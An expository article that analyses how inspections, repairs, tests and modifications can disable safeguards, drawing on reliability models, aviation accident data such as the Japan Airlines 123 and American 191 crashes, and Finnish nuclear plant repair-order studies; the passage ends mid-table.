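# Maintenance-induced failures: when repairing or updating a safeguard makes it fail

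## How repairs and updates can break a safeguard

A maintenance-induced failure is one that would not have happened if no one had worked on the equipment. For example, a mechanic might leave out a seal, a technician might forget to reopen a valve, or an engineer might install a software patch with a bug in it. Such failures matter most in safeguards, which are systems meant to prevent or limit harm, such as emergency pumps, alarms, and filters that block malicious network traffic. A safeguard can stand idle for years before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a badly reassembled production machine usually stops while people are running it.

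Leaving a safeguard alone does not help for long, though, because seals harden, valves corrode, and attackers find holes in old software. In *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, Hobbs (2008) observes that complex equipment would soon become dangerously unreliable without maintenance, but also calls maintenance a major cause of system failure. Whoever looks after a safeguard therefore has to decide how often to intervene. An intervention is any deliberate contact with the safeguard: an inspection, test, repair, replacement, patch or change of settings.

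The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this decision when its staff reviewed the tests that reactor licences required while a plant was running. A draft letter to reactor owners, released in *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements* (Marcus, 1993), reported that less testing could improve safety and spare the equipment, but that most of the tests were important and only a small fraction of the intervals should be relaxed. One of the changes was to test the pumps of one standby system quarterly instead of monthly.

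### A pump that runs in earnest once in thirty years

One example is a standby pump that cools a reactor when the normal supply fails. Operators test it every month, but the plant needs it only about once in thirty years. Each such occasion is called a demand, so the number of demands per year, d, is about 0.03. Operators run some 360 tests between one demand and the next, so almost everything that happens to the pump is maintenance.

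Suppose that the pump, if nobody touches it, develops a disabling fault once in ten years on average, so its decay rate, λ, is 0.1 per year. *Systematic Analysis and Prevention of Human Originated Common Cause Failures* (Laakso, 2006), a study of two Finnish nuclear plants, uses "failure" for the event in which an item loses its function and "fault" for the failed state that follows. The distinction is useful here because nobody sees the failure happen, since the pump is idle both before and after it. The fault is latent, meaning that it stays unnoticed until the pump is tested or needed.

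A safeguard's unavailability is the fraction of time during which it would fail if needed. If the pump is never tested, the chance that it is dead when needed after thirty years is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. With monthly tests and prompt repairs, a fault stays hidden for half a month on average, and unavailability drops to about 0.4%.

Now suppose that after one test in 200 the technician leaves the pump's outlet valve closed, and that the next monthly test reveals the mistake. The chance of a latent error, ε, is then 0.005, and the error makes the pump unusable 0.5% of the time. Testing now causes more than half of the pump's total unavailability of about 0.9%. That total is still roughly a hundredth of the risk with no tests, so stopping the tests would make no sense. But the valve could stay closed for much longer than a month if the test sends water through a bypass line back to the tank, because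 the pump would then pass every test with its outlet shut.

Plants seldom rely on one pump. They use redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the task needs so that a backup remains when one item fails. If two pumps are each unavailable 0.9% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable about 0.008% of the time. This calculation no longer holds if the faults share a cause. For example, a technician who works on both pumps in one morning from the same misleading procedure may leave both valves closed. If that happens in only one test round in a thousand, the pair is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about twelve times the figure for independent faults.

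Maintenance can cause a common-cause failure, in which several backups fail for the same reason. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency feedwater pumps started as they should have, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have warned the operators, and eight minutes passed before they noticed and opened the valves.

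### The bathtub curve

The decay rate in the pump example was constant, which is only sometimes true of real equipment. An item's failure rate is the chance per unit of time that it fails in the next moment, given that it has survived so far. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how this rate typically changes with age. It starts high and falls quickly over several weeks to a few months, as items with bad parts or bad assembly fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the item's life and climbs as materials wear out. The plot looks like a bathtub seen from the side. Engineers call the steep left end infant mortality.

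Whether routine replacement helps depends on where an item is on the bathtub curve, which plots failure rate against age. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year and whose chance of failing by t hours is 1 − exp[−(t/8000)^k]. The failure rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. NIST uses k = 1.5 and finds that about 30% of new pumps fail within five years. The rest of this table is calculated from the same formula.

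| k | Failure rate with age | A new pump fails within 5 years | A pump that has survived 5 years fails within the next 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 51% | 25% |
| 1 | constant | 39% | 39% |
| 1.5 | rises | 30% | 48% |

In the bottom row, an owner benefits from replacing every surviving pump at five years. In the middle row, the owner pays for new pumps and gains nothing, because an old pump is just as good as a new one. In the top row, replacement doubles the chance of failure because it swaps pumps that have lasted five years for untried ones.

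A repair can have the same effect even when it involves no new part. NIST acknowledges that a repair may leave a system as good as new, better or worse. Imperfect maintenance means work that leaves an item somewhere between as good as new and worse than before. *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance* (Reason and Hobbs, 2003) reports that 56% of forced outages at coal-fired power stations come less than a week after a planned or maintenance shutdown. Even a station that shut down every month would spend only about a quarter of its time in such weeks, so coincidence cannot explain the figure. Bad workmanship may not explain all of it either, because restarting a large boiler also strains it. Aircraft records going back to wartime bombers show a similar clustering of failures after maintenance.

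Preventive maintenance often requires aircraft mechanics to take apart systems that have nothing wrong with them. Hobbs notes that no surgeon would open up healthy patients at regular intervals to check that their organs were working.

### What goes wrong during the work

Much of the damage comes from omitted steps. Laakso's classification of maintenance errors begins with valves, breakers and fuses not returned to their operating positions, cables not reconnected, and tools or dirt left inside the equipment. *Maintenance Error*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, includes a case from October 2023. A Boeing 737-800 climbing out of Manchester gave a cabin pressure warning at about 13,000 feet because the air supply from both engines had been off since maintenance. The check before the aircraft returned to service had missed this, as had the crew's preflight checks.

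Other errors are wrong actions. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) gives crossed cables as the standard example and puts errors of timing and precision, such as a wrong torque setting, in a separate category. Laakso adds parts fitted backwards, wrong spare parts, wrong trip limits, and bolts that are too tight or too loose. In one of the Finnish records, somebody cross-connected two temperature sensors during a repair in April 1993. The work order reporting the false readings dates from September 1995, more than two years later. These sensors were not critical to the plant's operation, but crossed connections on a protective trip would have looked just as harmless from outside.

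Workers can also damage something they never meant to touch. Laakso mentions falling material hitting cables and small pipes, often in narrow spaces. SKYbrary reproduces data from a group of UK maintenance organisations in which damage through inattention makes up 16% of errors. This damage is hard to catch because a test after the job normally covers only the equipment on the work order.

Testing wears equipment out even when nobody makes a mistake. All four of the pumps that remove residual heat from the Vermont Yankee reactor suffered erosion, and the NRC thought the monthly tests might be responsible. The bypass lines let through only about 5% of the flow the pumps were designed for, and at such low flow the water recirculates inside the pump and erodes the metal. NRC's *Issue 159* describes similar damage in 1986 to every emergency service water pump at the Susquehanna plant. If the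 tests did cause the erosion at Vermont Yankee, the operators were following a schedule that looked sound but wore down every backup at the same pace. A test can also do harm more quickly. NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-61* describes how staff at the Sequoyah plant tested both residual heat removal pumps at once in December 1989 and found that one was running with no flow through it, which can make a pump overheat.

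At worst, an intervention causes the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. The direct-harm chance, p, is the probability that a single intervention does this. A test at a nuclear plant can be a first step towards such harm if it upsets the running reactor and forces an emergency shutdown, or trip, because other safety systems must then respond. Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, count trips as one of four harmful effects of testing, alongside wear, errors in restoring the equipment and time out of service. They call a test risk-effective if the risk from the faults it detects exceeds the risk it causes. For a quarterly test of the main steam valves at one type of US reactor, the detected faults represented a core-damage risk of about 5.2 in ten million per year, and the trips added about 1.8 in ten million. The test is risk-effective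 by a wide margin on these figures, but they leave out the other three harmful effects.

Time out of service is the simplest of those harms because it occurs even when nobody makes an error. If each monthly test takes the example pump out of service for four hours, the pump is unavailable for 48 hours a year. That is 0.55% of the time, more than the 0.4% that natural decay still contributes.

Replacing or upgrading parts brings two further dangers. The new design may contain a fault, and if engineers install it in every backup, the same fault can make them all fail. Laakso found that small plant modifications were a significant source of these common-cause failures, and recommended tailoring start-up tests more closely to each modification. A sound new part may also be incompatible with the old parts around it. For instance, a new version of a security filter may require a setting that the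 old configuration file does not contain.

The deadliest single-aircraft accident on record resulted from a faulty repair. After a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 scraped its tail on the ground, a repair team replaced the lower half of the rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds the cabin air in. The team should have joined the new half to the old one with one continuous plate under three rows of rivets. For part of the joint they used two separate plates, which left a single row of rivets to carry the load. The aircraft made more than 12,000 flights and went through six major checks before the bulkhead burst at that joint in August 1985, and 520 people died.

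### Why putting things back is harder than taking them apart

Many of these errors happen during reassembly. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, and Alan Hobbs explain why with the example of a bolt that carries eight nuts, labelled A to H. The nuts can come off in only one order, and each step prompts the next. They can go back on in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders, only one of which is right. If the mechanic may also leave some nuts off, the number of possible results rises to 109,601.

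These numbers are not error probabilities, because mechanics do not pick an order at random and many real parts fit in only one place. The argument depends more on where mechanics find the knowledge they need. During disassembly it is "in the world", in Reason and Hobbs's phrase, because the mechanic can see from the object what comes next. During reassembly it has to come from memory or a written procedure, often under time pressure and in a cramped, badly lit space. Sometimes the person who finishes the job did not start it. The finished assembly may also hide a mistake, as when a cover conceals a missing washer. If this is right, a connector that fits only one socket should prevent more errors than a reminder to be careful.

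In 1997, Hobbs interviewed experienced aircraft maintainers, who described 86 safety incidents, nearly all involving human error. They recognised more than half as something that had happened before. People's memory of similar cases is an imprecise measure, but this repetition suggests that the task matters more than the individual. If a few careless people were the main cause, we would expect the errors to vary more.

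### Failures from maintenance and failures from its absence

A failure is maintenance-induced if it would not have happened had nobody intervened. A pump can fail because a technician left its valve closed, or because nobody greased its bearing for five years, but only the first failure is maintenance-induced.

Published figures are often compiled without this test. SKYbrary defines maintenance error as an unintended failure to carry out a task according to its requirements, which covers both kinds. Its list of typical errors includes inadequate lubrication as well as wrong parts and loose objects. Its accident list even includes the Boeing 737-9 that lost a fuselage panel over Oregon in January 2024, although the bad installation took place in the factory. Airline accident statistics have the same problem. Hobbs cites one count in which maintenance is the primary cause of only 4% of the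 accidents that destroy a jet airliner, and another, from 2003, in which "technical/maintenance failure" is the leading cause of airline accidents. The second category could also include parts that simply broke.

Some accidents show both the risk of maintenance and the need for it. The faulty joint in the Japan Airlines bulkhead came from a repair, so the failure was maintenance-induced. But the airline could not have skipped the repair, because the tail was already damaged. The six major checks that followed included visual inspections of the bulkhead, and better inspection might have saved the aircraft.

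A manager who has only the combined total cannot tell which remedy to choose. Dry bearings are a reason to send technicians in more often, while missing seals are a reason to send them in less often or to check their work better.

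## Measuring the harm from maintenance: aviation accidents

Some of the earliest evidence that inspections can break aircraft comes from Royal Air Force (RAF) records of the Second World War. The biologist C. H. Waddington, who did operational research for the RAF, described this evidence in a book about the campaign against German submarines. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, Waddington wrote the book at the end of the war, but security restrictions delayed its publication until 1973.

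The researchers counted the repairs that aircraft needed in each ten hours of flying after a scheduled inspection. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) reproduces the result. Repairs rose sharply just after an inspection, then fell to about six per ten hours and stayed there until the next inspection, at around fifty hours. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". He also noticed that breakdowns did not increase as the next inspection approached. The second observation is more reliable. Crews may have reported more defects simply because an aircraft had just been inspected, but if the aircraft had been wearing out by fifty hours, the counts should have risen.

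Retellings differ on whose aircraft these were. Ignizio's graph is labelled Bomber Command, but his article also mentions Coastal Command, which hunted submarines. The aircraft almost certainly belonged to Coastal Command. Waddington's book is about that command's research section, and the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) also places the maintenance study there, supervised by Cecil Gordon, another biologist. Rosenhead's *Operational Research at the Crossroads* (1989) also attributes the study to Gordon.

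More importantly, the sources disagree about what the study achieved. Ignizio writes that better maintenance schedules and clearer instructions enlarged the effective fleet by more than 60%. The Air Ministry history describes a five-month trial with one squadron of Whitley bombers. In three of those months, the squadron flew 61% more per aircraft than its previous best. The history attributes most of the gain to better planning of the flying, because the squadron changed little about its maintenance beyond keeping the mechanics fully busy. If the two accounts refer to the same gain, as seems likely, that gain is poor evidence that fewer inspections make aircraft more reliable.

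### How airlines stopped overhauling everything

Stronger evidence came from the airlines. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* in 1978 as a report for the US Department of Defense. They plotted failure rate against age for many types of aircraft component and sorted the curves into six shapes.

| How the failure rate changes as an item ages | Share of item types |
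|---|---|
| Starts high, falls, stays level, then climbs (the bathtub) | 4% |
| Stays level, then climbs steeply | 2% |
| Climbs slowly throughout | 5% |
| Starts low, rises quickly, then stays level | 7% |
| Stays level throughout | 14% |
| Starts high, then falls and stays level | 68% |

Age is a reason to overhaul or replace a part only for the first three shapes, which cover 11% of the item types. For the 68% in the bottom row, an overhaul returns the part to the start of the infant-mortality period.

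Airlines had long assumed that nearly every part had a right age for overhaul. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, which entered service in 1959, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. The programme for the larger DC-10, which followed in 1971, scheduled them for seven. United spent about 4 million hours of labour on major structural inspections of the DC-8 before it extended the interval between them to 20,000 flying hours. For the Boeing 747, it reached the same interval after 66,000 hours of labour. Nowlan and Heap reported that reliability did not suffer, though this was probably due in part to the newer aircraft's greater built-in redundancy.

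The percentages are easy to misuse because they count types of item, so a reading lamp counts as much as a turbine disc. Discs kept strict age limits because a burst one can bring down an aircraft. Airlines were also already removing many parts on schedule, so some may never have reached the age at which they would have worn out. Nowlan and Heap still prescribed regular checks for latent faults in equipment such as emergency systems.

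### Why the published shares range from 3% to 42%

Accidents are much rarer than the repairs that wartime researchers counted, and writers usually report the share of them that involved maintenance. At the low end, in *A Preliminary Investigation of Maintenance Contributions to Commercial Air Transport Accidents*, Khan, Ayiei and colleagues (2020) found that maintenance contributed to 2.8% of the airline accidents on the official list kept by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. At the high end, in *An Inductive Approach to Identify Aviation Maintenance Human Errors and Risk Controls*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2022) repeat a figure of 42% for fatal US airline accidents, along with 26% from a safety report by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

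Two counts of accidents in smaller aircraft fall between these extremes. *How risky is maintenance?* (2021), a column from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, summarises a 2002 study by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), of private and other non-airline flying. For *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* (2019), Saleh, Tikayat Ray and colleagues read the reports of the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

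| Reported by | Accidents counted | Share | Rule for including an accident | Is neglect included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 35 of 1,277 in scheduled airline service worldwide, over 12 years from 2008 | 2.8% ± 0.9 | A published account points to a maintenance contribution | Yes |
| AOPA | 1,474 of 20,884 in US general aviation, 1988–1997 | 7.1% | The NTSB coded maintenance as a cause or factor | Probably |
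| Saleh and colleagues | 98 of 698 US civil helicopter accidents, 2005–2015 | 14% | The NTSB named maintenance or inspection as a cause | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 24 of 93 in IATA's 2003 report | 26% | A maintenance-caused event began the chain | Not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fatal US airline accidents, 1994–2004, without the September 11 attacks | 42% | Maintenance error contributed | Not stated |

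Maintenance accidents are more often fatal than other accidents, but this can explain only part of the gap. Khan and colleagues found that 20% of their maintenance accidents killed someone, against 14.7% of all accidents. That is seven of the 35 maintenance accidents, out of roughly 188 fatal accidents in the whole set. Counting only fatal accidents would raise the maintenance share to only about 4%.

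The method of finding cases probably matters more. Khan and colleagues searched the accident summaries of the Aviation Safety Network, an online database, for terms such as "mechanic" and "incorrectly installed". They would have missed a case if its summary left out the maintenance history. Their margin of ± 0.9 allows for chance variation but not for missed cases. The FAA analysts suspected that their own data missed cases too. They noted that other respected studies put the share near 20%, and thought the NTSB had often failed to give a maintenance code to accidents that deserved one.

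The 42% is the hardest figure to check. Jiang and colleagues took the IATA count, and apparently the 42% too, from a 2007 article by William Rankin of Boeing, and they do not explain who classified the accidents. US airlines had only about thirty fatal accidents in those years, so reclassifying three of them would change the share by ten percentage points. Any rule that counts every contribution from maintenance would also include Alaska Airlines 261, which crashed in 2000 because neglect had left a part of the tail without enough grease. More maintenance would have prevented that crash.

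For helicopters, we can roughly separate maintenance done badly from maintenance not done. Saleh and colleagues attribute 57% of the maintenance errors to faulty assembly or installation and 3% to wrong parts. Together these make up about 59 of the 98 accidents, or 8% of all 698. Another 35% involved a required task that nobody did, and some of those helicopters were flying with parts several hundred hours past their service life.

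Even this division is imprecise. In one case, a repair station replaced a tail rotor bearing but forgot to grease the new one, which seized 141 flight hours later. Saleh and colleagues class this as a task not performed, but the omission was part of a replacement job, so the failure was maintenance-induced. The 8% is therefore probably a little low.

Saleh and colleagues also describe an internal study by three helicopter operators whose definition avoids the problem. It counted only errors made on "an otherwise airworthy aircraft" that caused or significantly contributed to an accident. By that definition, maintenance errors accounted for 53 of 182 accidents (29%) to two series of Hughes and MD helicopters between 1982 and 2014. The figure may not apply to other helicopters because the study covered only two related designs.

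### Do helicopters crash more often just after maintenance?

Saleh and colleagues began with 1,628 helicopter accidents, excluding homebuilt and experimental aircraft. Only 698 of the reports (43%) recorded how many hours the helicopter had flown since its last inspection, and nobody knows why the others did not. If investigators were more likely to record the hours when they suspected maintenance, the 14% figure is too high. In the extreme case, where none of the other 930 accidents involved maintenance, the share would be 6%.

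The 14% figure could also be too low, because the NTSB could not explain 15% of the 698 accidents. Fire often destroys the evidence, and most helicopters carry no flight recorder. Saleh and colleagues therefore treat 14% as a lower bound, and their abstract gives a range of 14% to 21%. The share would reach 21% only if maintenance caused almost half of the unexplained accidents. If maintenance caused the same share of unexplained accidents as of explained ones, the total would be about 16%.

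Of the 98 maintenance accidents, a quarter happened within five flight hours of the last maintenance or inspection, 34% within ten and 51% within twenty. The final quarter happened after more than sixty hours. The abstract gives 31% for the first ten hours, a difference of about three accidents. Saleh and colleagues call the early cluster "maintenance error infant mortality".

The accident reports explain why some maintenance errors cause failures quickly. In Tucson in 2010, a technician apparently tightened the nuts on an engine's fuel connection only by hand, then inspected his own work. Vibration unscrewed the nuts, the helicopter lost power after about one flight hour, and all three people aboard died. In a fatal 2007 crash in Florida, a mechanic had not secured the joints that link the pilot's controls to the main rotor. He said he normally avoided errors by reassembling parts in the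 reverse order of disassembly, but had not done so this time. On another helicopter, a misaligned tail rotor gearbox took 68 hours to wear down its teeth.

But the raw percentages exaggerate the clustering. Every helicopter flies the first hours after an inspection, but fewer reach the later ones because the next inspection resets the count. US rules require an inspection every year and, for many helicopters that carry passengers, every 100 flight hours. A helicopter that flies 40 hours a year therefore never flies more than 40 hours between inspections. Other operators divide the inspection into smaller parts, which they do more often.

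Suppose accidents are equally likely in every hour of flight. If all helicopters flew 100 hours between inspections, 10% of accidents would fall in the first ten hours after an inspection. If the average gap is L hours and no gap is shorter than ten, the expected share is 10/L. Of all 698 accidents, whatever their cause, 21% fell in the first ten hours. An average gap of 48 hours would produce that figure even if maintenance had no effect.

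The accidents with other causes are a fairer comparison, since those helicopters flew under the same inspection rules. Based on the published percentages, about 113 of these 600 accidents happened in the first ten hours and 487 later, or 23 early accidents for every 100 later ones. Sixty-five of the maintenance accidents happened after ten hours. At the same ratio, about 15 maintenance accidents would have happened in the first ten hours, but there were 33.

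So maintenance accidents were about 2.2 times as frequent per flight hour in the first ten hours as later, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.5. Using the abstract's 31% would lower the ratio to 1.8. The clustering is real, but about half as strong as the histogram suggests if one assumes that every helicopter flew 100 hours between inspections, which would give a ratio of 4.6.

This correction could be wrong in either direction. Some of the unexplained accidents may have been maintenance accidents, and flights to check a repair may also be riskier for pilots. Both would put too many early accidents in the comparison group and hide part of the effect. But investigators may also look harder for a mechanic's mistake when the helicopter has just had maintenance, which would exaggerate the effect.

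### Three accidents that started with a repair

A faulty bulkhead repair made in 1978 caused the Japan Airlines disaster of 1985. When the bulkhead burst, escaping air broke off most of the tail fin and cut the lines of all four hydraulic systems. The 747 had four so that it could lose several and still fly, but the lines ran close together in the tail. The pilots kept the aircraft in the air for about half an hour, mostly by varying engine power. If researchers counted only the flight hours since the last inspection, they would start from a recent routine check and miss the repair that caused this accident.

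American Airlines 191 crashed because of a maintenance shortcut that the airline had adopted as a procedure. In March 1979, mechanics in Tulsa removed the left engine of the aircraft, a DC-10, to replace bearings in the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The manufacturer had recommended the replacement and instructed airlines to remove the engine first and then the pylon. American removed them together with a forklift, which saved about 200 hours of labour per aircraft and left fewer pipes and cables to disconnect. At some point during this work, the pylon pressed against the wing fitting and a flange cracked.

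Eight weeks later, the engine and pylon tore away as the aircraft took off from Chicago. The NTSB found that the separation cut hydraulic lines, which let the slats on the outer left wing retract. Slats are panels on a wing's front edge that help it keep lift at low speed. The left wing stalled, and the pilots had no warning because the missing engine had powered the stall alarm on the captain's side. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. Inspectors then found cracked flanges on six more DC-10s, at American and at another airline that used a forklift.

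A careful mechanic could have followed American's procedure exactly and still cracked the flange. In most of the helicopter cases, by contrast, somebody departed from the instructions. The accident is closer to Eastern 855, a 1983 flight on which all three engines lost oil because mechanics had fitted each with a part that lacked its seals. A faulty routine can damage every item it is used on, so counting accidents gives little idea of how many damaged aircraft are still flying.

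Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, over Oregon in January 2024. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. Nobody put back the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding up out of its fittings. The aircraft made 154 flights while the plug gradually moved upwards. Eight people had minor injuries, and nobody died.

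The NTSB's final report, from 2025, found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow its process for removing parts. That process required a record of each removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the part was reinstalled. Nobody created a record for the plug, so nobody knew to inspect it. The NTSB also found that the FAA had not done enough to make Boeing fix repeated lapses of this kind.

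The work took place in a factory, but the accident followed the same pattern as the helicopter cases. To repair one thing, people opened another that was sound and closed it with parts missing.

### What a share of accidents cannot show

The share of accidents caused by maintenance can change even when maintenance does not. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year and maintenance causes ten of them. If better pilot training halves the other 90, the ten maintenance accidents rise from 10% to 18% of the total. Anyone comparing two fleets or two decades therefore needs the rate of maintenance accidents per flight hour or per maintenance job.

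Data from Saleh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often maintenance accidents happen. US civil helicopters have had about 4.8 accidents per 100,000 flight hours since 2005. If 14% of these are maintenance accidents and a helicopter is inspected every 100 hours, there is one maintenance accident for about every 1,500 intervals between inspections. If only faulty assembly and wrong parts are counted, the estimate is one for about every 2,500.

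Even an accurate accident rate leaves out the crashes prevented when a mechanic found a crack in time. Nobody can count those, and US law does not allow a comparison group of helicopters that are never inspected. Accidents from skipped tasks hint at how many crashes maintenance might prevent. They make up about 34 of the 98 maintenance accidents, even though most operators presumably do the work. If one helicopter in twenty was behind on its maintenance, which is only a guess, then neglect was about eleven times as dangerous to those helicopters as bad work was to the rest.

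Airlines in Nowlan and Heap's time used a more direct method. They let a few engines or components run past the usual limit, took them apart to check their condition, and lengthened the interval for the whole fleet only if the parts still looked sound.

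## Measuring the harm from maintenance: nuclear plant outages, tests and modifications

Accident reports cover only maintenance errors that ended in an accident. Nuclear plants also have records of errors that staff caught before an accident, because they write a work order for each repair. These orders often show when somebody made a mistake and when somebody noticed it, even for safeguards that stand idle. Kari Laakso and several colleagues used the orders in their studies of the two Finnish plants, Olkiluoto and Loviisa.

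### What the repair orders contained

*Human Errors Related to Maintenance and Modifications* (Laakso, Pyy and Reiman, 1998) began with the two identical reactors at Olkiluoto. Two analysts in turn read all of the roughly 4,400 repair orders from 1992 to 1994 and picked out about 500 that might involve human error. They discussed the doubtful ones with maintenance foremen and kept 334. An error counted only if it was discovered after the mechanics had returned their work permit to the control room, so the count excludes mistakes that mechanics corrected on the spot.

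Of the 334 cases, 206 were single errors and two turned out to be due to ageing. The other 126 were separate orders describing only 37 events, each with several faults. In 14 of these events, which are the study's common-cause failures, people had repeated the same mistake on parallel equipment. In 12 others, one mistake affected several items because they shared a part. For example, one loose joint on a pressure gauge repeatedly let the pressure drop in several oil accumulators at once.

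The foremen had already given each order a cause code, but an analyst who relied on those codes instead of reading every order would have missed about two-thirds of the human errors. Only 100 of the errors carried the code for operating and maintenance personnel, while 113 were coded as "miscellaneous".

For Loviisa, the analysts did use codes to narrow down the plant's 14,091 repair orders from 1995 to 1997. They examined only orders coded for faulty installation, wrong settings, maintenance error or human error, and orders with a note that earlier maintenance had probably introduced the fault. Laakso compares the two studies.

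| | Olkiluoto, 1992–1994 | Loviisa, 1995–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair orders | about 4,400, all read | 14,091, screened by code |
| Single errors | 206 | 149 |
| Common-cause failures | 14 | 34 |
| – that disabled the equipment's function | 8 | 11 |
| – that came from a modification | 7 | 14 |
| – that began in a refuelling outage | 11 | 26 |
| – that began in an outage and lasted into power operation | 6 | 14 |

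At face value, Loviisa had less than a quarter as many single errors per repair order as Olkiluoto, but more than twice as many common-cause failures. The first difference may come entirely from the screening. Laakso reports a "hit rate" of two-thirds, which apparently means that two out of three selected orders involved an error, but this rate doesn't cover errors in the unselected orders.

Counts of common-cause failures that disabled the equipment are probably the most comparable, since these failures are hard to overlook. Olkiluoto had about 2.7 a year and Loviisa about 3.7. Most of the extra cases at Loviisa were milder, such as wrong readings on parallel instruments, and their number depends more on what staff choose to record.

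Repair orders are also a poor basis for an error rate because they record equipment that broke rather than jobs that people did. A rough upper limit is possible for modifications. Laakso mentions that the two plants made thousands of small modifications during the study periods, and 21 common-cause failures came from modifications. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about one modification in a hundred led to a detected common-cause failure.

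### Errors that outlast the outage

At Olkiluoto, 62% of the single errors began in a refuelling outage, the planned shutdown in which staff change the fuel and do most of the year's maintenance. This does not show that people work less carefully in outages, because so much more of the work happens then. Laakso and colleagues were surprised that about 39% of the single errors from outages were still present when the reactor was back at power.

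Common-cause failures seem to have lasted even longer. Across the two plants, 20 of the 37 that began in an outage (54%) were still present during power operation. With so few cases, the gap between 39% and 54% could be chance. But even if the two kinds of error last equally long, that is worrying, because it would mean a mistake on several backups is no easier to notice than a mistake on one. At Olkiluoto, one common-cause failure was discovered only when the reactor shut down automatically.

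Four of Loviisa's 11 disabling failures came from the same mistake. While the plant was cold, technicians fitted or repaired motor-driven valves and adjusted the switches that stop the motor when the valve is shut. Valves behave differently when hot, so settings that worked during the outage were wrong once the plant was running. In September 1996, for example, staff installed new valves on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. In October they found the valves leaking during power operation and had to close them by hand from the switchgear. A test after the job would have caught the mistake only if the valves had been hot.

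The tests missed other errors because they occurred in work that was not part of the planned job. Mechanics sometimes had to disconnect extra cables to reach a motor or valve. If they forgot to reconnect one, nobody checked it, because the work order did not mention it. A spare part can cause similar trouble when the manufacturer has changed its material or shape. The mechanic believes the new part is the same as the old one, so the change gets none of the review that a planned modification would.

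Instruments, control equipment and electrical equipment accounted for 60% of the single errors at Olkiluoto and for all 14 common-cause failures. Process valves, which risk analysts often include in their models, accounted for only 17% of the single errors. These shares may reflect the large number of instruments in a plant rather than the difficulty of working on them, but they suggest that a risk model built around misaligned valves leaves out many maintenance errors. Forgotten steps accounted for only 49 of the 206 single errors. More than half of the single errors fell into a mixed group that included loose connections, excessive force and accidental damage.

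Periodic tests revealed few of the common-cause failures. At Loviisa, they revealed two of the 34. Alarms revealed another ten, and staff discovered nine when they tried to use the equipment and eight by chance. Tests at Olkiluoto revealed a larger share, three or four of the 14, but also caused one or two, as the two reports give different numbers. Laakso and colleagues saw no support in these results for testing less often, though the best interval depends on more than these counts.

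Nine of Olkiluoto's 14 common-cause failures and 14 of Loviisa's 34 were in safety systems, but nobody calculated how these failures affected the risk of core damage. Laakso and colleagues also concluded that a plant without maintenance would be much less safe. They based this on having seen several items fail together from age because nobody had maintained them. That supports the claim that such a plant would be less safe, but they did not measure how much less.

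### When every backup fails at once

A single plant has too few common-cause failures for detailed statistics, so regulators and research institutes in several countries pool theirs in a database run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Failures due to Nuclear Power Plant Modifications* (2020) identifies 53 events that followed a modification, found by searching about 1,700 events for terms such as "design change".

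Twelve of the 53 (23%) were complete failures, in which every item in a group of backups stopped working. The share in the whole database is about 9%. The difference is probably because engineers tend to make the same change to every backup at about the same time. But the keyword search may exaggerate it, because reports on serious events tend to be longer and are more likely to mention a past modification.

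In 33 of the 53 events, engineers had fitted new or redesigned equipment. Seventeen followed a change to settings, lubricants, or test and maintenance procedures. Only one followed the replacement of a main component with a supposedly identical one. In that case, the new pump's flanges were made to a different standard from the plant's pipes, and the joints leaked.

In one modification meant to make testing safer, engineers added an interlock to an emergency shutdown system so that staff could test it without stopping the reactor. Errors accumulated during the design, and the finished version disabled the shutdown function. Nobody noticed for more than two years. At another plant, engineers replaced four of six transmitters but kept damping values meant for the old ones, and the new transmitters unnecessarily set off the automatic system that releases the reactor's pressure.

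The analysts could tell how long the fault had lasted in 37 of the events. Staff found 25 of these faults within about a year, but ten took more than two years to find, including a few that took more than eight. If routine tests miss a fault for eight years, they probably cannot detect it, so testing more often would not have helped.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025) covers errors that people make before an accident begins and that leave equipment unable to respond. Of 1,709 events in the database, 397 had codes indicating such an error in operation, testing or maintenance, or a faulty procedure. These events made up 14% of the mildest events but 47% of the complete failures (64 of 137), a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

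The analysts then examined 51 complete failures in detail. About 22 arose in repairs or preventive maintenance, 14 in tests, eight in modifications and eight in normal operation. The total exceeds 51 because a few events fall under two headings. In one case, a switch left in the wrong position after a test disabled both of a plant's emergency diesel generators. In another, painters accidentally sprayed parts of both generators. Elsewhere, staff ran two unrelated tests at the same time and lost both pumps that remove heat from a shut-down reactor.

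| How people found the failure | 53 events after modifications | 51 complete failures from human error |
|---|---|---|
| Test or maintenance | 31 | 20 |
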